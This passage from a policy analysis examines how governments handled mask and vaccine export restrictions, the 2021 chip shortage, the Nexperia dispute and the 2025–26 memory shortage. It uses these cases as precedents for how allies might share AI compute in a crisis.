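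Canada had some leverage. Canadian mills supplied pulp for American medical masks and gowns, and nurses from Windsor, Ontario, crossed the river every day to work in Detroit's hospitals. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau pointed to these ties but said that Canada did not plan to retaliate. On 6 April 3M and the administration agreed that the company would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from China, and would continue to supply Canada and Latin America.

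The threat of retaliation may have persuaded Washington to let the exports continue, but the settlement also gave it so many more masks that it could allow them and still have more than before. Latin America benefited too, though it had much less leverage than Canada. When the United States then imposed a formal export ban on respirators, surgical masks and gloves, it exempted Canada and Mexico (Pelc 2020, *Can COVID-Era Export Restrictions Be Deterred?*). The exemption fits either explanation, because those two neighbours were the most closely tied to American supply chains.

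A similar settlement for compute would be harder to reach. 3M could fill the gap from its factories abroad, but American cloud companies already buy most of the world's accelerators and would have no comparable foreign source.

### How many governments restricted exports

Newspapers covered disputes but not routine deliveries, such as a lorry of gloves crossing from Germany into Austria with a valid permit, so case histories can't show how often governments kept supplying their allies. Counts of trade measures are broader. Global Trade Alert, Evenett's team at the University of St. Gallen, published early figures in *Tackling Coronavirus* (Evenett 2020) and later ones in *Chinese whispers* (Evenett 2020). The World Trade Organization published its own count in *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020).

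| Date in 2020 | Governments restricting exports | Goods | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 24 | Medical goods and medicines | Evenett |
| 21 March | 54 | Medical goods and medicines | Evenett |
| Early April | about 75 | Medical goods and medicines | EUIdeas |
| 23 April | 80 | Any good restricted because of Covid-19, including food | WTO |
| 4 September | 91 | Medical goods and medicines | Evenett |

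Global Trade Alert and the WTO secretariat use different counting rules. Global Trade Alert includes requisitions that block exports in practice, and even official appeals to producers not to sell abroad. According to VoxEU's *Trade policy responses to the COVID-19 pandemic*, its researchers search government websites, news and social media in several languages and check each lead. The WTO secretariat also had to use websites and news reports, because by 23 April only 13 members (39 with EU states counted separately) had notified it of new restrictions.

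The WTO's total falls from 80 to 54 if the EU, which had a single scheme, counts once. A count of measures also can't show how strict they were, because a licence requirement counts the same whether officials approve every application or none.

The number of governments with export restrictions more than doubled in ten days. Copying explains some of this, and the Commission gave other countries' restrictions as one reason for its own. But the virus was reaching new countries in the same weeks, so we can't tell from the counts how much of the increase came from the multiplier effect and how much from a shock that hit everyone at once.

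Ninety-one governments is fewer than half of the world's, but most of the others had little to withhold. In 2018 only 25 countries exported more than $10 million worth of ventilators. For compute, the main supplier states are a better guide. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea restricted medical exports, and the Netherlands was part of the EU scheme. Evenett's team found no restrictions by Japan, or by Canada, Mexico or New Zealand. Australia stopped people from buying protective equipment in shops and sending it abroad, but let its manufacturers export. Rich countries do restrict exports when something they need suddenly runs short, though not all of them do.

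### Did retaliation deter anyone?

Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist, tested this with Global Trade Alert's data for January to May 2020. He broke the restrictions down by exporter, target and product, which gave 10,261 observations covering 75 restricting countries and 157 trading partners. Countries that restricted exports to a partner did not face more restrictions from that partner in return. The relationship was slightly negative and not statistically significant. India used export restrictions more than any other country, but its partners mostly did not respond in kind, because many of them needed its medicines.

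The more pandemic goods a country imported, the more restrictions it faced, and this measure of need was the best predictor of being a target. That is what price insulation would predict, and it suggests that an ally that relies heavily on imported compute would be more exposed to restrictions. Pelc also reports from related work that restrictions are more likely when a few countries dominate production, as they do at almost every stage of the AI chip supply chain.

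But his test misses cases where a government drops a planned restriction because it fears retaliation, since that leaves no restriction to count. The 3M dispute may be one such case. His data also have no time dimension, so they can't show whether a country retaliated a few weeks later. Pressure sometimes worked without a matching export ban, too. After talks with the White House, India resumed exports of the drug hydroxychloroquine to the United States while keeping other restrictions. The United States had many ways to pressure India besides medical goods, far more than Denmark has to pressure the United States.

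### How long the restrictions lasted

Most governments called their restrictions temporary. WTO (2023) found that they had lifted 83.7% of their Covid-related export restrictions by mid-May 2023, leaving 21. But progress was slow, and 45 of 117 were still in place in October 2021, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Unrepealed trade restrictive measures worth $1.5tr imposed on world imports*.

Global Trade Alert's data show restrictions being lifted more slowly. According to IDOS's *Export Curbs on Essential Goods in the Wake of COVID-19* (2021), the number of medical export curbs in force peaked at 147 in April 2020 and had fallen only to 100 in 2021, 99 of which looked set to last to the end of that year. The gap probably comes partly from the broader definition and partly from measures with no end date, which stay on the list until someone finds evidence of repeal. Either way, an ally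 should not assume that an emergency restriction will end with the emergency. The EU scheme lasted ten weeks, but *COVID-era Trade Policy Interventions Affecting Medical Goods* (Evenett, 2022) found that some governments removed theirs very slowly or not at all.

Masks themselves became plentiful much sooner. China made about 20 million a day in January 2020. By April it was making around 200 million a day of the simpler kinds alone, according to official figures that Evenett cites. Companies elsewhere also started making them. The Swedish hygiene firm Essity, for example, redirected production to masks from April (Gustafsson 2020, *Essity changes core business to manufacture protective masks*). A government that held back masks in March could therefore expect far more of them by the summer. It could not expect the supply of accelerators to grow as quickly, because chip factories take far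 longer to build.

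## Covid-19 vaccines: contracts, export controls and donations

Masks were already on sale when the pandemic began, but Western governments had no approved Covid-19 vaccine to withhold until December 2020, so governments had most of a year to settle by contract who would get the first doses. Vaccines are therefore a better guide than masks to a compute shortage that governments see coming.

### Buying before approval

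In an advance purchase agreement, a government commits to buying a product that may never reach the market, in return for a place in the queue. *Reserving COVID-19 Vaccines for Global Access* (So and Woo) added up the publicly disclosed agreements as of 15 November 2020, when no Western regulator had yet approved a vaccine. Buyers had reserved 7.48 billion doses from 13 manufacturers, and 51% of those doses were for high-income countries with 14% of the world's people, according to HealthDay (2020). Canada had reserved the most per person, nearly five full courses each, according to CSPI's *A Glimmer of Hope for Equitable Global Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*. The United States had reserved 800 million doses, a little over one course per person. A month later, Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Weekly COVID Vaccine Research Update* (2020) listed no confirmed purchases by low-income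 countries.

For a single country, ordering more vaccine than it needed was prudent. Suppose each vaccine candidate has a 50% chance of success. A country that orders one course per person from a single developer has a 50% chance of getting nothing. If it places the same order with four developers, and their chances are independent, that risk falls to about 6%. It will then get two courses per person on average, and possibly four. The US government sensibly spread its orders in this way. It signed large contracts for six candidates, three of which had no authorisation from the American regulator during the main vaccination campaign (Bown 2023, *The WTO and Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience during a Pandemic*).

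The problem arises when every rich country does the same. If countries with 14% of the world's people each order four courses per person, they have claimed enough to vaccinate 56% of humanity. Any surplus may eventually go to others, but in the first months each dose that fills one order delays another. *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* (Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi, 2022) adds that each deal pushes other governments to sign one too, for fear of being left out. This is how hoarding spreads in an assurance game. By June 2021 it was clear that several vaccines worked and that the 16 billion doses on order were far more than the world was likely to need, yet buyers then signed another 43 agreements for 4 billion more.

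Bown argues that paying only for doses lengthens the queue for everyone behind the buyer, whereas paying for a factory adds capacity that can serve others once the first order is filled. Innovations in Healthcare (2021) reported that Canada had bought plenty of doses, but by February 2021 it had received very few and was vaccinating more slowly than most rich countries. A government that reserves existing cloud capacity for an emergency is in a similar position, because the value of its claim on someone else's chips depends on its place in the queue.

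### How four suppliers served themselves first

The United States limited vaccine exports without formally banning them, by using rated orders, the priority orders that the Defense Production Act allows. Under these contracts, companies had to deliver the government's first 100 million or more doses before they could supply anyone else. Their suppliers of filters, bags and raw materials had to give those orders the same priority. Manufacturers could use these inputs only for doses the government had ordered, not for an extra batch for a foreign customer. Pfizer's first contract, from July 2020, had no priority rating, but in it the government promised not to resell the doses to any third party, so officials would have had to renegotiate before passing any on to an ally.

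Foreign manufacturers could hardly tell this from a ban. From March 2021, companies in India and Germany accused Washington of blocking exports of vaccine inputs, and French president Emmanuel Macron repeated the charge. Trade data later showed that no embargo existed. The uncertainty about exports also hurt the United States. Bown thinks Pfizer and Moderna probably put more of their new capacity in Europe in early 2021 because they did not know when they could export from American plants.

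Britain relied on its contract with AstraZeneca, the Anglo-Swedish company that made the vaccine developed at Oxford University. The contract gave Britain preferential supply and imposed heavy penalties for failure, according to The Conversation. The EU had bought doses without reserving production capacity, and its vaccination campaign started slowly. In late January 2021 the EU began to require authorisation for vaccine exports. In March Italy used this power to block 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia, and France publicly supported the decision. Australia was a friendly country with a valid order, but it had few infections and little to withhold in return.

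India restricted vaccine exports the most. Its government had not paid to expand vaccine production in 2020. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, had expanded with its own money and with funds from the Gates Foundation and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). In return, it had promised doses to poorer countries. In February 2021 its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, asked foreign governments to be patient because the company had "been directed to prioritise the huge needs of India", as quoted by Science Chronicle (2021). Deliveries abroad slowed in March, and the government restricted exports in April when a huge wave of infections hit the country. Serum made more than 600 million doses between April and October and exported none.

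Bown accepts that India may have had good public health reasons to vaccinate its own people first, but he objects to its taking doses that foreign donors had helped to pay for. The United States also kept its doses, but it had made clear from the start that it would, whereas India forced its largest manufacturer to go back on its commitments. The American approach is less damaging to a dependent state, which has time to look for another supplier.

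### The AstraZeneca dispute

In May 2020 AstraZeneca made an agreement with the British government and Oxford University that gave Britain priority for 100 million doses, its lawyer later told a court (DW, *EU seeks fines for AstraZeneca over COVID vaccine delays*). In August it signed a contract with the EU for an initial 300 million doses. The contract required the company to use "Best Reasonable Efforts" to make the doses but did not guarantee delivery, according to the British law firm Browne Jacobson. One clause referred to production in the EU, and another to production in both the EU and the UK. The company also assured the EU that it had no other obligations that conflicted with the contract, according to EU Reporter.

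In early 2021 AstraZeneca had production problems and had to cut its forecast for deliveries to the EU by the end of June from 300 million doses to 100 million. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said that Britain had signed first and would therefore get its doses first. The EU wanted all customers to accept the same proportional cut.

The EU had the better legal argument. According to an analysis published by LSE (2021), the "best efforts" clause covered production problems but not a prior promise to someone else. If AstraZeneca wanted to serve Britain first, it should have put that into the EU contract. The company had promised Britain preference and the EU fair treatment. It could not do both, and it broke the contract that would cost it less to break. A cloud company that had sold emergency capacity to both the US and Danish governments would face the same choice, and a rated order would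 make the American contract much more expensive to break than the Danish one.

On 29 January, as it introduced its export scheme, the European Commission also moved to invoke Article 16 of the Northern Ireland Protocol, which let either side suspend parts of the arrangement. The protocol, part of the Brexit settlement, kept the border between Ireland and Northern Ireland open to protect the peace settlement. Vaccines could therefore have crossed the border and gone on to Britain without an export permit. The Commission backed down within hours, after protests from London, Dublin and Belfast.

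The EU never cut off vaccine exports to Britain, perhaps partly because British firms supplied Pfizer's European plants with lipids, the fatty molecules that enclose the active ingredient. Bown and Bollyky (2021), in *The World Needs a COVID-19 Vaccine Investment and Trade Agreement*, think fear of losing such inputs probably helped keep finished vaccines moving. The contrast with Australia supports their view, but it is only one pair of cases, and blocking a single shipment to Australia was a much smaller step than stopping all exports to Britain.

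The Commission sued AstraZeneca in Brussels, and the court ruled on 18 June 2021. The judge found a "serious breach" because the company had not used its British plants for the EU's order, according to Sun Journal. The Commission had asked for 120 million doses by the end of June and 300 million by the end of September, but the court ordered only 80.2 million in total by 27 September, and AstraZeneca had already delivered more than 70 million. The court also found that the EU had no right of priority over other customers, according to the company's statement in American Pharmaceutical Review's *AstraZeneca Welcomes Court Ruling on Supply of COVID-19 Vaccine to Europe*. BioPharma-Reporter's *AstraZeneca and the EU both claim victory in court battle* (2021) lists three delivery deadlines, the first on 26 July. By then the worst of Europe's shortage was over. The two sides settled in September.

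The EU had a written contract, a fast court and a defendant within that court's jurisdiction, but it still did not get its doses when it needed them. Other governments could not easily learn from its contracts either, because the Commission had blacked out several clauses, including definitions of "best reasonable efforts" and rules on donating or reselling doses. The EU's General Court did not order the Commission to disclose these clauses until July 2024, as reported in JURIST's *EU court orders increased transparency in COVID-19 vaccine contracts* (2024).

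### COVAX and the Indian halt

COVAX was a pool meant to supply vaccines to 193 countries, rich and poor. The World Health Organization, UNICEF, CEPI and the vaccine alliance Gavi ran it. Quartz reports that it aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. In the early months it relied on the Serum Institute, from which it expected 110 million doses by May, according to South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus India*. In March Gavi told participating countries that these deliveries would be late. Later that year Dental Tribune reported on an investigation that concluded COVAX had never gained control over its supplies. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* puts more of the blame on rich countries' separate deals with manufacturers.

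| Date | What COVAX had announced or expected | What it had | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Access to nearly 2 billion doses | 870 million confirmed purchases; most of the rest were options | Duke Global Health Innovation Center |
| March 2021 | 110 million doses from Serum by May | 28 million from Serum | South China Morning Post, Gavi |
| Mid-May 2021 | 2 billion by the end of the year | 68 million shipped | Quartz |
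| Later in 2021 | 2 billion by the end of the year | about 435 million shipped | Dental Tribune |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion by the end of the year | 957 million delivered | *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* |

India's export halt hit COVAX hard in the spring because Serum was its biggest supplier. A UNICEF official said uncertainty about deliveries had changed and slowed vaccination plans, according to Devex. Poonawalla first hoped to resume exports by June, then by the end of the year. Shipments to COVAX restarted in November, eight months after they had stopped, Jerving reported in *Serum Institute of India resumes COVAX shipments of COVID-19 vaccines*.

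But the halt explains only part of the 2021 shortfall of a little over a billion doses. Serum's firm commitment was for 200 million, with options for up to 900 million more. Even if COVAX had received every dose that Serum made from April to October, leaving India with none, it would have fallen roughly 400 million short. RTI International's independent *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) concludes that heavy dependence on a single source was the main limit on supply before 2022. That is as much a criticism of COVAX's planning as of India. Allies that rent nearly all their compute from a few American companies are taking the same kind of risk.

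### Who shared, and when

The EU exported a great many doses while its export scheme was in force. In October 2021 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that it had sent more than a billion doses to over 150 countries in ten months, about as many as it had delivered to its own citizens. Most went to paying customers, and only about 87 million went to poorer countries through COVAX. A count of trade measures would show one vaccine export restriction each for the EU and India, even though the EU blocked very little and India's largest producer exported nothing for half a year.

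Canada benefited from this openness. Its first Pfizer doses came from Belgium, because the company's plant in Michigan was supplying the US government. In March 2021, the White House announced that it would lend 1.5 million AstraZeneca doses to Canada and 2.5 million to Mexico. The American regulator had not authorised that vaccine, so the loans did not delay anyone's vaccination in the United States. Canada and Mexico were also the two countries that Washington had exempted from its ban on mask exports a year earlier.

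Larger American donations began in June 2021, when about half of the US population had received a first dose and demand at home was slowing. In July the government signed a contract to buy 500 million doses from Pfizer to donate through COVAX. By early March 2022, COVAX had delivered twice as many donated doses to poorer countries as it had bought for them, according to Thornton and colleagues. By then COVAX had more vaccine than it could easily use.

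The United States eventually donated or pledged 3.3 doses per head of its own population, Australia 2.33, Denmark 1.03 and India 0.01, according to the Lowy Institute's *Pledged vaccine donations*. These totals combine deliveries with promises and don't account for how quickly doses arrived, even though one dose in March 2021 was worth far more to someone at high risk in Zambia than three in 2022.

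### What the delay cost

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccines prevented about 14.4 million deaths in their first year. They fitted a model of the epidemic to reported deaths in 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines. To measure the effect of unequal supply, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened under a different distribution of doses.

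*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* uses a model that divides populations by age to estimate how many Covid-19 deaths faster vaccination would have prevented in twenty low- and lower-middle-income countries. Vaccinating people at the same daily rate per head as selected rich countries would have prevented between 54% and 94% of deaths, depending on the country and the comparison. If the countries had received no extra doses but had got their first ones as early as rich countries did, this would have prevented between 6% and 50% of deaths.

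The first range is an upper estimate of the harm from supply nationalism. It rests on the assumption that the twenty countries had enough nurses, refrigerators and willing patients to vaccinate as fast as the richest countries. It also gives them extra doses without subtracting those doses from anyone else, so it combines the effect of unequal sharing with the effect of making too little vaccine. The second scenario comes closer to isolating the effect of delay. Its range is very wide, but even a few per cent of the deaths in twenty countries would be many people.

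Sharing vaccines sooner might have harmed rich countries less than their leaders feared. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* covers 152 countries and compares several sharing rules, such as exporting doses once everyone over 65 at home has been offered two. In the model, more sharing greatly reduced deaths in poorer countries, with only limited increases in some donor countries, as long as donors still vaccinated their most vulnerable people in time. In some scenarios, donors also kept social restrictions in place for longer, a burden that death counts don't include.

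### Hoarding, delay or too few factories?

There is plenty of evidence of hoarding. Most of the early orders were a reasonable precaution in case some vaccines failed, but the extra 4 billion doses ordered after June 2021 are much harder to defend. Still, a government determined to hoard would not have allowed the export of half its production, as the EU did, or donated its surplus, as the United States later did.

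Most of the record is better described as delay. Bown and Bollyky note that India, the United States, the EU, Britain and China gave locally made doses to their whole eligible populations, including people at low risk, before COVAX had enough for health workers elsewhere. Similarly, in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, rich countries bought nearly all of the vaccine, and nine of them agreed to give away 10% only after deciding that they had enough left for themselves (Bollyky and Bown, 2020, *The Tragedy of Vaccine Nationalism*). The EU was a partial exception during Covid-19, since it exported to paying customers while many Europeans were still waiting.

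If states share only after meeting their own needs, the prospects for compute are worse than for vaccines. A person needs two or three doses, so a government can tell when it has enough. A cyber-defence agency that has scanned all the country's hospital software can go on to scan the banks, then the power grid, and then everything again with a better model. A state racing for a decisive capability could also always use more compute. Allies waiting for a surplus might therefore receive nothing during the crisis.

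Bown argues that the underlying problem was the shortage itself, and that governments should have spent far more on factories, far earlier. In an example he takes from other economists, the pandemic costs the world $1 trillion a month, so opening the factories three months sooner saves $3 trillion. More supply also weakens the motive to hoard. In *The COVID-19 Vaccine Production Club*, Evenett, Hoekman and colleagues (2021) expected vaccine nationalism to become less tempting as more approved vaccines went into production, and the donations of late 2021 and 2022 support that prediction.

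*Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access* (Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole, 2023) attempts to separate the two causes. In its model, sharing out the existing vaccines in proportion to population would not have stopped the pandemic. Stopping it in about a year would have required vaccinating 60% more people with the actual distribution, or 32% more with an equal one. On these figures, fair allocation could have removed almost half of the shortfall, and only extra production could have removed the rest. Allocation matters more when the aim is to protect the old and the sick, because that takes much less vaccine than stopping transmission, which requires vaccinating nearly everyone.

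Vaccine makers went from almost no doses to billions in a year, partly because governments had paid for factories before the trials were over. Chip factories take too long to build for governments to expand the supply of compute this way in an emergency. They could only divide what already exists, so allies would need to build any extra capacity before a crisis.

### A trade agreement with penalties

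Bollyky and Bown anticipated much of this in 2020, before any vaccine was ready. They compared vaccine allocation to a prisoner's dilemma and proposed an agreement that governments could enforce. Members would pay into a common fund that invested in many candidates and shared out the successful vaccines according to medical need. They would also promise not to restrict exports to one another, and if one broke that promise, the others could stop sending the inputs its factories needed. Bollyky and Bown's example is a vaccine ingredient that comes mostly from a Chilean tree and is processed in Sweden. Although neither country made vaccines, both could have put pressure on those that did.

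The plan is for governments to join before the trials, when none of them knows whose vaccine will work and each has a reason to join as insurance. Once the results are in, those with successful vaccines would prefer to leave. Bown calls this a problem of time inconsistency. His 2023 version of the plan tries to solve it with penalties that take effect quickly, because an ordinary trade dispute would take too long. He also suggests that the World Trade Organization could hold a stock of key inputs and withhold them from any member that broke the rules, since friendly governments might otherwise go easy on each other.

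Bown concedes that the plan can't bind a country that makes everything it needs at home, because the others would have nothing to withhold. Thornton and colleagues expect a binding system to be very hard to set up, and they think rich countries would be the most likely to lose from one. They point out that years of negotiation over influenza vaccines had produced only a narrow, non-binding framework. Later talks on the WHO Pandemic Agreement met similar resistance. Bollyky and Bown admit that politicians think short-term. Politicians also tend to worry more about angering voters than allies, whatever voters actually think about donating doses.

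The events of 2021 raise a more basic doubt about whether anyone would carry out the threat. When India stopped exporting vaccines, the United States controlled several inputs that Serum needed, which was almost exactly the position Bollyky and Bown had described. But with thousands of Indians dying every day and Serum's chief executive publicly accusing Washington of an embargo, the United States sent emergency supplies.

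Allied governments would probably face the same difficulty over compute. The United States is not self-sufficient in AI chips, so in principle it could join an agreement of this kind, and the other members would have something to withhold. But if the United States took back cloud capacity during a wave of cyberattacks, South Korea would have to decide whether to stop memory chip shipments to a country whose hospitals were also under attack and whose troops help defend South Korea.

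## The chip shortage of 2021 and later chip disputes

In January 2021, while the EU was arguing with AstraZeneca over vaccines, carmakers around the world were shutting assembly lines because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each. The shortage lasted about two years, and there is no known case of one American ally banning chip exports to another because of it. Allies have a better record on chips than on masks or vaccines, and chips are much more similar to compute. But several of the reasons governments didn't ban chip exports don't apply to a data centre that is already running.

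### How carmakers ran out of chips

Carmakers hold small stocks of parts and rely on deliveries arriving just before they need them. When they closed their plants in spring 2020, they also suspended their chip orders, according to Clarke's *Germany asks TSMC to prioritize automotive chips*. People stuck at home were buying laptops and other electronics, so chipmakers gave the free capacity to the makers of those products. By the time car sales recovered, the production lines were full. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) found that chip factories ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, which is very high for machinery that needs regular maintenance. Factory fires, winter storms and Covid-19 closures then reduced output further.

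Most of the missing chips were old designs. Carmakers needed microcontrollers, the small chips that control parts such as brakes and windows. These had features between 40 and 250 nanometres wide. Some of the scarce analogue chips used 800-nanometre processes, which date from around 1990. TSMC's newest factories could not fill the gap because they make different kinds of chips.

Buyers made the shortage look worse by ordering more than they needed. Suppose a factory can make 80 chips, two customers need 50 each, and the factory fills the same share of each order. Each customer gets 40. If one orders 62.5 instead, it gets about 44 and the other gets about 36. If both order 62.5, each gets 40 again, but the factory has orders for 125 chips when the real need is 100. CNAS describes how manufacturers expanded in response to such double-booking, overshot real demand and made heavy losses. Memory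 of those losses is one reason they built too little capacity before the AI boom.

The brokerage Susquehanna put the wait between order and delivery at nearly 26 weeks in December 2021, about twice as long as before the pandemic. Among the buyers who answered the Commerce Department, the median stock of hard-to-get chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days. With stocks that low, an outbreak that closed a chip plant in Asia for two weeks could stop an American assembly line.

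Carmakers produced nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, and some analysts think this cost them more than $210 billion in revenue, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Fortune (2022) gives 11.3 million vehicles, with another 3.8 million projected for 2022. These estimates depend on unverifiable assumptions about how many cars the companies would otherwise have built.

### Letters to Taiwan and questions for firms

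Governments mostly asked for help. In January 2021 the German economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to ask his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, to stress to TSMC how much German carmakers needed extra capacity, according to Autoblog (2021). The US and Japanese governments made similar appeals through diplomatic channels. Wang called in Taiwan's main chipmakers and assured Germany that everyone would do their best.

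GPPi (2021) reports that Taiwan's health minister raised the possibility of exchanging chips for German vaccines when Taiwan was struggling to get any. By July 2021, only 1.6% of its people were fully vaccinated. Taiwan still did not make chip deliveries conditional on vaccines.

TSMC said it moved capacity to car chips and raised its output of microcontrollers by about 60% in 2021. But GPPi, a Berlin think tank, judged in October that the German appeal had not yet helped. Both may be right, because a wafer spends months in the factory and its chips then need packaging and testing, often in another country. Covid-19 closed packaging plants in Malaysia that summer. It is also unclear whether the letters influenced TSMC, since it had commercial reasons to supply carmakers once they were ordering again.

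Zhu (2021), in *One letter, two false signals*, objected to the German request on principle because other customers had ordered first, so political pressure on behalf of carmakers meant asking TSMC to take chips from customers who had not cancelled. The objection is fair, and it would be stronger in a compute emergency, when the firms losing capacity might include suppliers to hospitals in a third country.

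In September 2021 the U.S. Commerce Department asked companies along the whole supply chain, including foreign ones, about their stocks, orders and bottlenecks. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she would have to compel answers if firms refused. More than 150 companies responded, including nearly every major chipmaker. A few responses were incomplete, and in January 2022 she said officials would go "company by company" to get the rest (Shepardson (2022), in *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*).

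After collecting this information, the department did not tell anyone whom to supply. It concluded that private firms were best placed to deal with the immediate shortage. American officials set up a system to spot Covid-19 outbreaks near chip plants abroad and worked with allied governments on safety measures to keep those plants open. They also brought carmakers and chipmakers together, and Ford announced a partnership with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries after one of these meetings.

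Firms did most of the allocating because only they knew enough to do it. A health ministry can give seized masks to any hospital, but an economy ministry that seized chips would need to know which of thousands of part numbers each factory was missing. Even many carmakers did not know where their chips came from.

Export bans also would have done little for the governments that could have imposed them. Taiwan had few domestic chip buyers to protect because its car industry is small, and its economy depends on exporting chips. The United States had many angry carmakers, but the chips an American export ban would have kept at home were not the ones they needed. TSMC also relies on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, so any government that withheld its country's contribution to the supply chain risked losing another country's.

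Mutual dependence doesn't always restrain allies, though. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan cited security concerns and tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. There was no shortage, and both countries were American allies. Japan did not fully lift the restrictions until 2023, although Korean factories kept running on licensed shipments and other supplies.

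### Hoarding by firms that expected to be cut off

Some of the extra orders in 2020 and 2021 came from Chinese companies that feared American controls. Huawei stockpiled chips before a US rule cut it off from most of its suppliers in September 2020. In April 2021 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that companies, especially Chinese ones, had gone from holding almost no stock to three to six months' worth. He blamed the American sanctions for the global shortage. Xu had an interest in blaming Washington, and nobody has shown how much of the shortage this stockpiling explains.

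The effect could still have been large. A company that raises its stock from one month's supply to four over a year has to buy 15 months' worth of chips in 12 months, or 25% more than it uses. The extra demand ends when the company reaches its target stock, but until then it competes with everyone else's orders. Nienaber (2021) reports that the Trump administration's actions against Chinese chip factories also worsened the delivery problems in some cases. Tariffs also contributed to the shortage. Roberts and Lamp (2021) report in *Want to know what future battles over globalization will be about?* that American imports of Chinese chips fell by half, and that neither other countries nor American factories made up the difference.

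So a government that practises security denial against one country can cause a shortage in friendly countries. The same could happen with compute if countries that expect new American controls book capacity early. Even if the United States intended only to stop diversion to China, a Danish company would also wait longer for capacity.

### Nexperia: an export block without a shortage

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It is based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which the government had not used since 1952. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions while production continued, and was meant to keep Nexperia's products available to Europe in an emergency, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs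 invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

Dutch officials said Nexperia's chief executive had improperly transferred money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. The United States had put Nexperia's parent, Wingtech, on its export blacklist, and the Netherlands was trying to get Nexperia exempted from a rule that extended such restrictions to subsidiaries. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed nearly all of Nexperia's shares under a trustee.

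China halted exports of Nexperia's finished products on 4 October (Daily Sabah, *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*). The halt was effective because Nexperia sends about 70% of the chips it makes in Europe to China for finishing (BBC, *China to ease chip export ban in new trade deal*). Later that month, Nexperia told customers that it had stopped sending wafers to its own Chinese plant (Automotive Logistics, *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*). Because China controlled the finishing plants and the European management controlled the wafers, each side was able to block the other for a few weeks.

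The dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia hurt carmakers that had no part in it. AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) reports that Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico. According to WardsAuto, Honda's finance chief put the loss in North America at 110,000 vehicles. The Nation Thailand's *Honda lowers full-year profit forecast* (2025) gives the estimated cost as 150 billion yen.

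Talks between Washington and Beijing eased the dispute. On 1 November the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would take measures to let trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants resume. The Dutch economy minister said in his government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) that the Netherlands "has been informed by China and the U.S." about the deal. On 19 November he suspended his order and, in *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), called the suspension a constructive step after a show of goodwill by China.

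Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponised interdependence fits this episode better than any theory of shortage. China had legal power over a hub, used it while chips were plentiful, and eased the pressure as the dispute moved towards a settlement. But it got only part of what it wanted, because the Dutch court's measures stayed in place. The case is also mildly encouraging about allies, because the United States got the chips moving again for Europe as well as for itself. However, American car plants needed the chips, and the Dutch had little say in the bargain.

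The company remained split after the deal. By September 2026 Nexperia's Chinese arm had rebuilt its own supply chain, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Dutch side was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. In November it sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they had set up a competing supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). A week later the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct the business or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no force in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

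The two halves took about a year to begin replacing what the other had supplied, even though these chips are among the simplest on the market. A European government that lost access to American accelerators would need far longer to replace them, and it would start with less than half of a supply chain.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The current memory shortage is the closest precedent for compute, because AI caused it and every accelerator contains memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all acknowledge that they have favoured high-bandwidth memory, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. High-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, the standard working memory in phones and computers. Memory makers had also cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. CNAS reports that some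 DRAM prices rose by over 600% in 2025.

The largest buyers have secured their supply by contract. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its memory capacity into binding multi-year agreements (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). By July 2026 it had signed five-year agreements with five leading data-centre customers and was close to signing with five more (Wang, 2026, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*). The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) describes Samsung and SK Hynix as sold out until 2029. As with vaccines, early contracts have settled who gets much of the supply before any emergency begins.

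Everyone else competes for what is left. In November 2026, customers were receiving only about half of the DRAM they requested, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). Requests are a poor measure of need, though, because some buyers are probably ordering too much, as they did in 2021. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* mentions reports of hoarding by street traders and large manufacturers in markets from Shenzhen to California. Binding contracts should reduce over-ordering, because a customer who must pay for every chip it orders has less reason to order more than it needs.

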